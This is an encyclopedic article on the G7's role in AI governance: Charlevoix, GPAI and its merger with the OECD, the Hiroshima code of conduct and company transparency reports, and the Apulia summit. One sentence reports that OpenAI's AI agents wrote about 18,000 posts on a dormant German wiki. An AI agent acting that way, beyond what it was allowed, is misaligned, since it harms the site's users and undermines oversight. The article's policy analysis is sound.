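# The G7 in AI governance: Charlevoix, the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima AI Process

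## 2016–2024: From the first ministers' texts to the Global Partnership on AI

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of large advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Since 2016, G7 members have issued statements of principle on artificial intelligence (AI), founded an expert body called the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), written a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and coordinated export controls. Only the export controls are legally binding, and members enforce them through their own laws.

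### How the G7 works

The G7 began in the 1970s as a forum for a few governments to discuss the world economy. Its leaders still meet once a year, and the host country holds the presidency for the calendar year and sets the agenda. Canada's agenda in 2018 covered economic growth, gender equality, jobs and the environment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The G-7 Summit in Charlevoix, Canada*. The group has no treaty, no permanent secretariat and no means of punishing a member that breaks a promise. It works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text or have a sentence removed. A summit's main text is the communiqué, which all the leaders normally endorse.

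Much of the detailed work happens in separate meetings of ministers. The declaration from the digital ministers' meeting in Paris in May 2026 illustrates the routine (G7, 2026). The ministers continued projects from the Italian and Canadian presidencies, drew on the output of other G7 working groups, thanked business and labour groups for their advice, and welcomed the American presidency of 2027. For research, they relied on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The OECD wrote a discussion paper on open AI models and helped develop a tool that small firms can use to assess their readiness for AI. Unlike the G7, the OECD has a permanent staff, which helps explain why AI work that starts at a G7 meeting so often ends up there.

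No one enforces G7 promises. The closest thing to a check is the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, an outside body that scores every member on a selection of each summit's promises. In *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit, the group put average compliance with digital promises at 74%, slightly below the 78% for G7 promises in general. These scores depend heavily on what the leaders promised. In *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, Byrd (2020) assessed a pledge to "explore ways" to advance and share work on AI. A member earned full marks by acting on three of the pledge's four parts, such as exploring ways to understand the subject better or to share results. Every member scored 100%, including the United States, which for most of the period under review was refusing to join the AI body that the other six supported.

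### Takamatsu and Turin

Japan brought AI to the G7 in April 2016, when its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, hosted a meeting of information and communication technology ministers in Takamatsu, the first of its kind in 21 years. Takaichi presented eight principles for the development of AI, which according to The Japan Times (2016) included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. She wanted the G7 to lead an international discussion that would turn such principles into non-binding guidelines.

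Accounts differ on how far the other ministers agreed. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, a presentation on behalf of Takaichi's own ministry, recorded that the participating countries agreed to the proposal. The Japan Times reported at the time only general support for further discussion. The transcript in *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016) fits the newspaper's account better. In it, Takaichi listed the guidelines among the things Japan itself would work on. The meeting's most concrete goal was to bring another 1.5 billion people online by 2020, and the heads of the British, EU, Italian, American and German delegations did not mention AI in their closing remarks. Takaichi did call on the G7 to develop AI principles with the OECD and other international organisations, and the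 OECD adopted a set three years later.

Meanwhile, Japan continued working on its own draft. In July 2017 an expert group at the ministry published guidelines with nine principles: collaboration (meaning that AI systems should work with one another), transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. The wording was mild; developers should, for example, "pay attention to" the controllability of their systems. The experts wanted to avoid burdening developers excessively and described the guidelines as non-binding "soft law".

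The G7 leaders discussed AI for the first time in May 2017, at Taormina, under Italy's presidency. In September the industry and technology ministers met in Turin and declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI, a phrase that has recurred in G7 texts ever since. An annex from the G7 (2017) comes closest to defining it, with the statement that governments should advance AI in harmony with their laws, policies and values. Each government could therefore decide for itself what the phrase meant. The ministers acknowledged the importance of research, of discussion with industry and civil society, and of preparing workers, but they adopted no principles for developers. They cited the Japanese guidelines only as one example of an exchange of views, and they looked to the OECD to support further work.

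### The Charlevoix Common Vision

G7 leaders first gave AI substantial attention in 2018, under Canada's presidency. In March, innovation ministers met in Montréal and issued a preparatory statement (G7, 2018) that built on the Turin meeting. On June 9, at their summit in the Charlevoix region of Quebec, the leaders issued the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (G7, 2018), which contains twelve commitments.

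Most of the commitments concern the economy and the workforce. The leaders promised to support retraining, promote the use of AI by small companies and encourage investment in research that would earn public trust. Gender equality, a Canadian priority that year, recurs throughout the list. The leaders promised to involve women and marginalised people in developing AI, counter harmful stereotypes and encourage investment to help unpaid caregivers. Safety gets less space. Governments would promote industry research on safety and assurance, and would "provide guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes". On digital security, the leaders favoured voluntary codes of conduct, which the G7 also chose for advanced AI in 2023.

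Nearly all the commitments begin with verbs such as "promote", "support", "encourage" and "facilitate". The firmest verb, "ensure", applies to privacy rules that were already in force. The document has no deadlines or budgets and assigns no body to follow up, so a government could satisfy much of it with programmes it was running anyway.

In the twelfth commitment, the leaders opposed "discriminatory trade practices", including forced technology transfer, requirements to store data locally, and compulsory disclosure of source code. American diplomats used the term "forced technology transfer" for Chinese rules that require foreign firms to share technology in return for market access. Ermert (2018), in *IP, AI, Health Commitments Mere Footnotes In Quarrel Between G6 And Trump?*, counted the subject among the "US favourites" that leaders took up in the communiqué to ease tensions with Washington.

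President Donald Trump first supported the Charlevoix communiqué and then left the summit. At the closing press conference, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that Canada would retaliate against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. In response, Trump withdrew his support and posted that he had instructed his representatives "not to endorse the Communique" (Fortune, 2025). The Congressional Research Service called the lack of consensus unprecedented.

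The status of the Common Vision after this was a little unclear. Trump's post concerned the communiqué, while the Common Vision was a separate document, one of eight declarations that the leaders issued that day, according to the catalogue entry for Global Affairs Canada's *Charlevoix common vision for the future of artificial intelligence* (2018). The United States and Japan had declined to endorse a side agreement on plastic waste in the oceans, but the Congressional Research Service mentioned no such refusal for AI. On paper, then, all seven governments still supported the Common Vision. Ermert nonetheless described its commitments as those of the "G6" leaders, and the quarrel over tariffs drew most of the attention that the AI text might have had.

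### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

Canada and France already had a more ambitious plan. On June 7, 2018, the day before the summit opened, Trudeau and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), which called for an international study group on AI. That December, at a G7 conference, the two countries announced a mandate for the group, now named the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

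The AI panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess published climate research for governments. Under its mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the AI panel was to become "a global point of reference" for research results and best practices. It would write reports and assessments at its members' request, set up working groups, and track AI work at the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations to find gaps. It would cover subjects ranging from scientific advances and economic change to human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Its analysis was also meant to "guide AI policy development".

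Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI* reported that the founders planned a steering committee, a secretariat and an annual conference of experts, and meant to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz, France, in August 2019. That month, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (Nature, 2019) urged governments to support the panel and shield it from undue influence.

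At Biarritz, every G7 member except the United States backed the proposed panel. The Trump administration argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. It had some reason to see the panel as aimed at the United States, since Canada and France both regarded it as a check on the free-market American approach, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The United States was still refusing to join in January 2020, when, according to Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* (2020), the White House was appealing to its European allies to avoid overregulating AI.

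In May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, including the United States. The Principles are a non-binding recommendation in two parts. Under the first part, those who build and run AI systems should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, make their systems robust and secure, and accept accountability for them. The second part advises governments on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation. Brookings credits the G7 meetings of 2016 and 2017 with starting this work, and the Principles have probably spread further than anything else that grew out of the early G7 texts. The G20 later based its own AI principles on them.

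The Principles also gave Washington a foundation it could accept. The United States proposed building the new body on them and supported placing its secretariat at the OECD. It also narrowed the body's role. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to the Associated Press report in Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*. The United States joined on those terms on May 28, 2020, during its own G7 presidency. Kratsios justified the change of mind by pointing to China, whose companies he accused of trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance. South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China* reports that he admitted the administration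 was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements.

The name also changed, from "panel" to "partnership". Northeastern University was already using the new name in January 2020, four months before the United States joined, so US membership did not cause the change. Brookings says it did, because the administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The founders may have offered the new name as a concession during the talks. The change in the mandate was more important and caused trouble later.

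### GPAI at work

GPAI began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members: the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia. A council of ministers set its direction, and an executive council handled business between the ministers' meetings. A small secretariat worked from the OECD under its agreement with Canada and France.

A Multistakeholder Experts Group did the substantive work, with members from universities, companies, civil society and government. Its four working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind modern AI, co-chaired the group on responsible AI, and Science|Business called him the partnership's star recruit. Two national centres supported the experts, one in Montreal (CEIMIA) and one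 in Paris at Inria, France's computer science institute. The Canadian government promised the Montreal centre CAD 10 million over five years, and Quebec added CAD 5 million. A third centre, in Tokyo, joined later. Montreal hosted GPAI's first summit in December 2020, online because of the pandemic, and the chair then rotated among members.

It is hard to find a government that changed course because of a GPAI working group's report. Brookings, which called GPAI "the right idea at the right time", names none. It describes "a dearth of useful outputs" and traces the problem to the compromise of 2020. Many of the experts believed they had joined to recommend policy, as the original mandate implied. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy, through bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical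 tools for carrying it out. These two mandates conflict, and the experts grew frustrated. Brookings gives no count of reports or readers, so its assessment of the outputs is an informed judgement.

The OECD was meanwhile producing the kind of practical material GPAI was supposed to make. Its network of experts, ONE AI, contributed to a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, and work on tracking incidents in which AI causes harm. Brookings reports that experts who wanted results drifted towards the OECD. Governments were paying for two secretariats in the same building, working on much the same subject.

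GPAI's structure and funding added to its problems. The Montreal and Paris centres oversaw all the working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Governments cannot easily fund another government's research centre, and GPAI had attracted members partly by telling them that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff also changed often. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 the contribution to GPAI's secretariat was EUR 54,000 per member. If all 29 members had paid in full, the total would have been about EUR 1.6 million, though the national centres had their own budgets.

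GPAI's defenders point to its membership, which grew from 15 to 29 in four years and came to include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings considers this growth GPAI's clearest success, at a time when international cooperation was generally weak. A CIRSD essay on what AI governance can learn from nuclear governance suggested that GPAI had perhaps the strongest state backing of any international organisation concerned with AI. Both claims are fair, and they show that governments wanted to join GPAI, but they don't show whether governments used its work.

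### The merger with the OECD

The original arrangement ended after members failed to agree on a new hosting agreement with the OECD to replace the one due to expire in December 2023. They extended the existing agreement by six months, and a group of 18 members met five times to look for a solution. In the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) describes the choice as either keeping the existing structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The executive council chose the joint body in March 2024. It approved the final text on June 26, four days before the extension ran out, and gave ministers two days to object. The partners announced the result at a GPAI meeting in New Delhi on July 3 and 4. The OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries.

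For governments, the main gain was equal standing. All OECD and GPAI members now belong to one partnership and decide by consensus, whether or not they are in the OECD. Most of the money comes from the OECD's core budget. Countries that do not pay into that budget owe EUR 20,000 a year, well under half the earlier contribution. A Plenary of all members meets at least twice a year, approves the work programme and admits new countries. Ministers meet as a Council to give general direction, and a smaller Steering Group prepares decisions.

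The merger gave GPAI's experts a larger community but less independence. It combined GPAI's four working groups with the OECD's six, which covered subjects such as AI incidents, computing power and climate, and risk and accountability. Under the new procedure, the secretariat drafts an outline of a report with the relevant experts and submits it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comment. The secretariat then writes the full document in consultation with the experts. The document can carry the GPAI and OECD logos only after the Plenary approves it. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo have seats on the Steering Group but are non-voting observers in the Plenary. Experts can publish projects outside the official programme under a separate "affiliated" brand, after members have had three weeks to comment, but must find funding elsewhere.

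This settles the old argument about the mandate in governments' favour. A report that the Plenary has approved is more likely to reach the officials who might use it, and Brookings expected GPAI's work to feed more directly into OECD recommendations. But any one member can now block an official report, which leaves GPAI with less independence than the Nature article asked for in 2019.

By 2026 GPAI had 46 member countries plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger. New members must adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, show that they play an active role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate qualified experts. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that existing members do not interpret the human rights condition very strictly. Ministers met as the GPAI Council in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside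 India's AI Impact Summit. Through GPAI, the OECD also supports a reporting framework for the G7, in which companies describe how they apply the group's code of conduct for advanced AI.

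## 2023–2026: The Hiroshima code of conduct and the reports filed under it

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had introduced the public to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. In late April the digital ministers met in Takasaki and adopted a statement promoting "responsible AI". The Washington Post reported that they agreed on five principles for new technologies, which were the rule of law, human rights, due process, democracy and making use of opportunities for innovation. In May the leaders met in Hiroshima and started a separate process for generative AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), explained that the technology's rapid development and spread had become an important issue for the international community.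 The process also gave Japan another chance to win support for guidelines for developers, which Takaichi had proposed in Takamatsu in 2016.

The digital ministers met online on September 7. Over the summer the OECD had compiled a report on the G7 members' main concerns, which included disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and security. In their statement, G7 (2023), the ministers called a code of conduct for developers one of "the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten principles it might build on. On October 30 the G7 leaders welcomed 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct that explains the same 11 points in more detail.

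The final texts were firmer than the September draft in some places but weaker on technical standards. The final principle on sharing information covers incidents, which the draft version did not mention. Developers were now supposed to implement their risk management policies as well as disclose them, and an eleventh principle dealt with training data, personal data and intellectual property. The draft had called for "alignment with" recognised standards, while the final version called for their adoption "where appropriate".

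On December 1 the ministers completed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework (G7 (2023)). It has four parts: the OECD's report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects with bodies such as the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, for example on countering disinformation.

In the same text, the ministers extended the principles from developers to "all AI actors", a term that also covers those who deploy, provide or use advanced AI. These actors should apply the original 11 principles "when and as relevant and appropriate". They should also follow a twelfth, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about emerging risks. The code of conduct still addresses developers. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications included the wider principles in its AI guidelines for business.

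### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* gives each action a short heading and some explanation. The actions fall into eight groups.

| Purpose | Actions | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk reduction | 1, 5 | Test systems before and after release, including with independent outsiders, and reduce the risks they find; adopt and disclose policies for managing risk |
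| Incident handling | 2, 4 | Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release; share information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia |
| Public reporting | 3 | Publish a report on every significant new release, covering its capabilities, limits, suitable uses and test results |
| Security | 6 | Protect models, data and servers against hackers and insiders |
| Content marking | 7 | Use watermarks or similar methods, where technically feasible, so that people can identify AI-generated content |
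| Research and public benefit | 8, 9 | Prioritise research on risks, and develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education |
| Standards | 10 | Help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate |
| Data protection | 11 | Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Action 1 is the longest and includes a list of dangers to test for. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The Charlevoix Common Vision of 2018 contained nothing this specific on safety.

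The code is much vaguer about what a developer should do with the results. Under the code, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not define the term or set a threshold at which a company must delay a release. Developers should not build or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but each company has to decide what counts as substantial. The code calls for independent testing but does not specify who qualifies as independent or how much access testers should get. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the code, and there is no body to hear complaints. The G7 presented it as guidance for companies while governments worked on more detailed and lasting rules.

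### The reporting framework

The ministers had promised in December 2023 to develop monitoring tools. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, they gave this job to the OECD (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). A task force of 17 organisations advised on the design. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, its members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in 10 countries from July 19 to September 6, 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*).

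The OECD opened the framework on February 7, 2025, and set a first deadline of April 15. Thirteen companies had committed to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All thirteen filed a report, though Amazon was six months late.

The questionnaire, which the OECD published as *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections:

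- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting
- governance and incident management
- content authentication
- safety research
- human and global interests

Most questions were open-ended, and there was no page limit. Each organisation confirmed that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. Organisations must renew their reports every year. The OECD may ask for supporting information in private, and may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. Since nobody routinely checks the answers, the OECD would mostly have to learn of such cases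 from outsiders.

### One action, from the code to the answer

Testing before release is an example of how the code and the OECD's questions fit together. Under action 1, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In question 1c, the OECD asks each organisation to describe how it tests whether a system is fit for "moving beyond the development stage".

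OpenAI was fairly specific about testing in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They had access to successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also named outside testers of its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. It linked to its system cards, which contain test results for each model.

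Readers can see in the system cards what OpenAI published about the tests and ask METR or Apollo whether the account is right, but they cannot find out what the testers discovered that OpenAI left out, or whether the findings ever delayed a release. The example was also nearly a year old when OpenAI filed its report, and the answer does not establish that later models received the same treatment.

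Anthropic answered the same question with a single sentence pointing to its website, as it did for most questions in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The page, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, is detailed and marks which practices relate to the G7 code, but Anthropic has since rewritten parts of it. The July 2026 version describes a compliance framework that Anthropic first published in December 2025, eight months after filing the report. Without an archived copy, a reader can no longer tell what Anthropic was reporting in April 2025.

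The code has had less visible effect on the sharing of incidents (action 4). Anthropic's report mentions an agreement to exchange information on threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic (*Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Almost three years after the G7 asked developers to work towards standards for sharing such events, the company said it was "past time" to define them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

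### Studies of the first round

Sources give different totals for the first round because they counted at different times. The OECD's list of reports, which gives the date of each one, explains the differences:

- **19 reports** had come in by April 23, 2025.
- **20** was the total after TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed in May. The OECD analysed these 20 in September.
- **24** was the total after four more organisations filed in October and November. An outside review in January 2026 covered these 24.
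- **25** was the final total, after the Indian company Infosys filed on December 29.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* states that the September analysis covered all 25 reports, but five of them did not yet exist.

Perset and Fialho Esposito presented that analysis in *How are AI developers managing risks?* The OECD (2025) summarised it favourably, saying that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools. The evidence came from the companies' own descriptions, and only from companies that chose to file. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, emphasised how widely the answers varied. Companies also often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, Hersey noted, which makes it hard to attribute the practices they described to the G7 code.

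*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, is the most thorough review so far. They read the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or might use it. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey doesn't represent the AI field as a whole. Even in this group, about half knew of the framework but not its details.

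They found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The reports were also hard to compare, because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. A third of the reports made heavy use of links. These problems arose partly because many questions required companies to say whether they did something, but not how.

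Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, Microsoft's at 60, and one from Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school, at 14. Length is a crude measure of detail, though, and Anthropic publishes a great deal elsewhere.

Filing seems to have helped some companies internally. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, many of them valued coordinating departments, agreeing on terms and clarifying who was responsible for what as much as the published report. This is probably the best evidence that the framework changed anything inside companies, but it comes from the companies themselves.

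Making the reports easier to compare might make them more useful but also discourage companies from filing them. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little if outsiders can't tell its report from a weak one, while a company with weak practices has reason to resist comparison. They cite objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports, raised in interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 participating organisations. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, which published the review, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud division. The review is nevertheless quite critical of how the large developers answered.

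In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader group, searching public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The study does not test the G7 reports and leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed, but it does show how little companies tend to disclose without a standard list of risks to address.

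Saeri and colleagues describe the G7 framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified", but they also see it as a possible first step toward laws that use its questionnaire as a template. Climate reporting began with inconsistent voluntary disclosures, then acquired a common format and eventually became mandatory in some countries. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. That cut followed a legal requirement, however, so it offers little support for reporting that remains voluntary.

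### Version 2.0 and the missing developers

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on May 28, 2026, during France's presidency. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 has a simpler structure for small firms and distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

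These changes address several complaints about the first round, since companies in similar roles should now answer similar questions. They do less to improve verification. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies disclose which parts of a report outsiders had audited, when, and with what findings. The OECD did not mention this among its main changes, and it still publishes submissions without checking their content.

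More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD published 31 reports on October 2, 2026, and four more in November. Only about 20 of the organisations on the pledge list had filed by then. The other reports came from organisations that had not publicly pledged, including Anthropic. Nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November, and all nine had passed the 12-month renewal limit.

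Holding the G7 presidency seems to encourage a country's organisations to file. No French organisation filed in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports in October 2026, during France's presidency, were French. The OECD lists no report from Italy or the United Kingdom in either round, although Italy held the presidency while the OECD designed the framework, and two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, sat on the task force.

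OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both rounds. Google filed in 2025 and probably again in 2026, when the OECD's list includes an American organisation whose name is missing. Several other leading developers are absent:

- **Meta** helped design the framework but has never filed.
- **Mistral AI**, the French developer, also helped design it and pledged to use version 2.0, but has not filed.
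- **xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, has never filed.
- **Amazon** filed in 2025 and pledged to do so again, but has no report for 2026.
- **Chinese developers** have filed nothing. China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI, so its companies are probably not eligible.

Meta and xAI do publish safety policies elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), both companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legal deadlines seem to have motivated Meta and xAI more than the G7's invitation did. The institute also found that the five companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. The G7 code also leaves numerical thresholds and independent audits to the developers.

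### The Friends Group

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to win support from governments outside the G7. It had 66 member countries and regions by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that takes part in the process. The group of governments has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo, and announced an Action Plan for the year at the second meeting, in March 2026.

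A parallel Partners' Community began in February 2025 with 16 organisations and had 38 a year later. Its members include AI companies, United Nations agencies, the World Bank and non-profits. They help the governments put the Hiroshima principles into practice and encourage developers to file reports. One member, CAIDP, welcomed the first reports in June 2025 but urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments would not give people's rights enough legal protection.

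Joining the Friends Group is voluntary, and member governments don't have to make their companies file reports. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, whose organisations were not eligible to file under the OECD's rules. They recommended opening the reporting framework to every member of the group. Of the 35 reports that the OECD published in October and November 2026, 30 came from organisations in G7 countries.

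## 2024–2025: Work, development and business adoption under Italy and Canada

The code of conduct was already written when Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024. Italy prepared the reporting framework but concentrated on how AI would affect workers, courts and poorer countries. Canada's 2025 programme was mostly about getting governments and small firms to use AI, and by then the word "safe" had almost disappeared from the G7's AI texts.

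### The Apulia summit

The G7 leaders met at Borgo Egnazia, in Apulia, from June 13 to 15, 2024. In their communiqué, they asked labour ministers for an action plan on AI at work and welcomed Italy's decision to set up an AI Hub for Sustainable Development. They also welcomed a toolkit for governments that use AI, set up a contact group on semiconductors, and promised to develop a "brand" for companies that take part in the reporting framework.

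The leaders wanted to make their national AI regulations more compatible, but accepted that approaches "may vary across G7 members". They promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes to develop a shared understanding of how to manage risks.

### Pope Francis's address

On June 14 Francis became the first pope to address the G7 (Associated Press, *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven*, 2024). He read out only part of his text because speakers had limited time (U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops, *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*). The full address is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

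Francis described AI as a tool whose benefit or harm depends on how people use it, like the flint knives that people used both to cut hides and to kill each other. But he considered AI unusual because it can adapt to its task and choose among options independently of the user, whereas a knife stays under the control of the person holding it. He added that neither users nor programmers would fully control the more advanced systems.

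He based his main argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice when it picks one of several possibilities using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human decision also requires a practical judgement about what is at stake, which Francis called *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' term for practical wisdom. He concluded that people must always make decisions about human lives, and that human dignity depends on proper control over what AI programs choose.

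Francis illustrated this with software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software uses data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. Francis objected that such data can carry prejudice, and that people change and can surprise those who judge them. Better data might solve the first problem but not the second. He did not discuss the prejudices of human judges, which are the usual reason given for using such software. Three months later the G7's labour ministers took a more favourable view, at least for the workplace, saying that trustworthy AI could reduce human bias by giving decision-makers quantitative evidence.

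Francis applied the same reasoning to war, saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He urged governments to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and ultimately to ban their use.

The leaders thanked Francis for his contribution and took up some of his concerns. The closest they came to his position on human decision-making was to say that AI must not interfere with judges' decision-making power or independence. But this statement accompanies the announcement of a new G7 group on justice, so it may reflect the concerns of justice officials more than the Pope's. The leaders also shared his worry about a widening gap between rich and poor countries and promised to help close it. They did not adopt his general rule that humans must make the important decisions.

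They called for a framework for "responsible" military AI that complies with international humanitarian law, but did not propose a ban on AI weapons. They also encouraged more states to endorse a political declaration on military AI.

### The action plan on AI and work

Labour ministers adopted the action plan in Cagliari on September 13, 2024, as an annex to the G7's *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). Its main actions for governments are to:

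- retrain workers, support those who lose their jobs and monitor the effects on employment
- develop standards for testing systems that affect workers' rights or safety, such as recruitment software
- enforce existing law on privacy, discrimination and workplace safety, if necessary with penalties
- encourage employers to tell workers and job applicants when they use AI, and to explain it on request
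- promote human oversight and clear ways to seek redress
- promote consultation and collective bargaining with workers' organisations over the introduction of AI

The ministers also wanted better protection for people who label and review training data, many of whom work in poorer countries. They said employers should remain responsible for employment decisions even when an AI system makes them. This falls short of what Francis asked for, because it still allows AI systems to make those decisions.

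All of the actions are "policy options for G7 members to consider". The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD welcomed the passages on consultation and bargaining. Its main complaint, in *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*, was about what the ministers had left out of the rest of their agenda.

The ministers asked the OECD and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, to report on progress. The two organisations sent members a questionnaire and in 2025 published the results as the G7's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use*. The ILO estimates that generative AI could automate most of the tasks in 25 million G7 jobs, or 6.5% of the total, and would probably change another 109 million.

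Some of the measures in the compendium are new. A French decree of June 2025 requires the national framework of workers' skills to cover AI. An Italian law of September 2025 established an observatory on AI at work, with unions and employers taking part. The British government is working with 11 large companies to train 7.5 million workers in basic AI skills. A German insurer for the construction industry uses an AI system to select sites for safety inspections, and the share of visits that uncover violations has risen to 64%.

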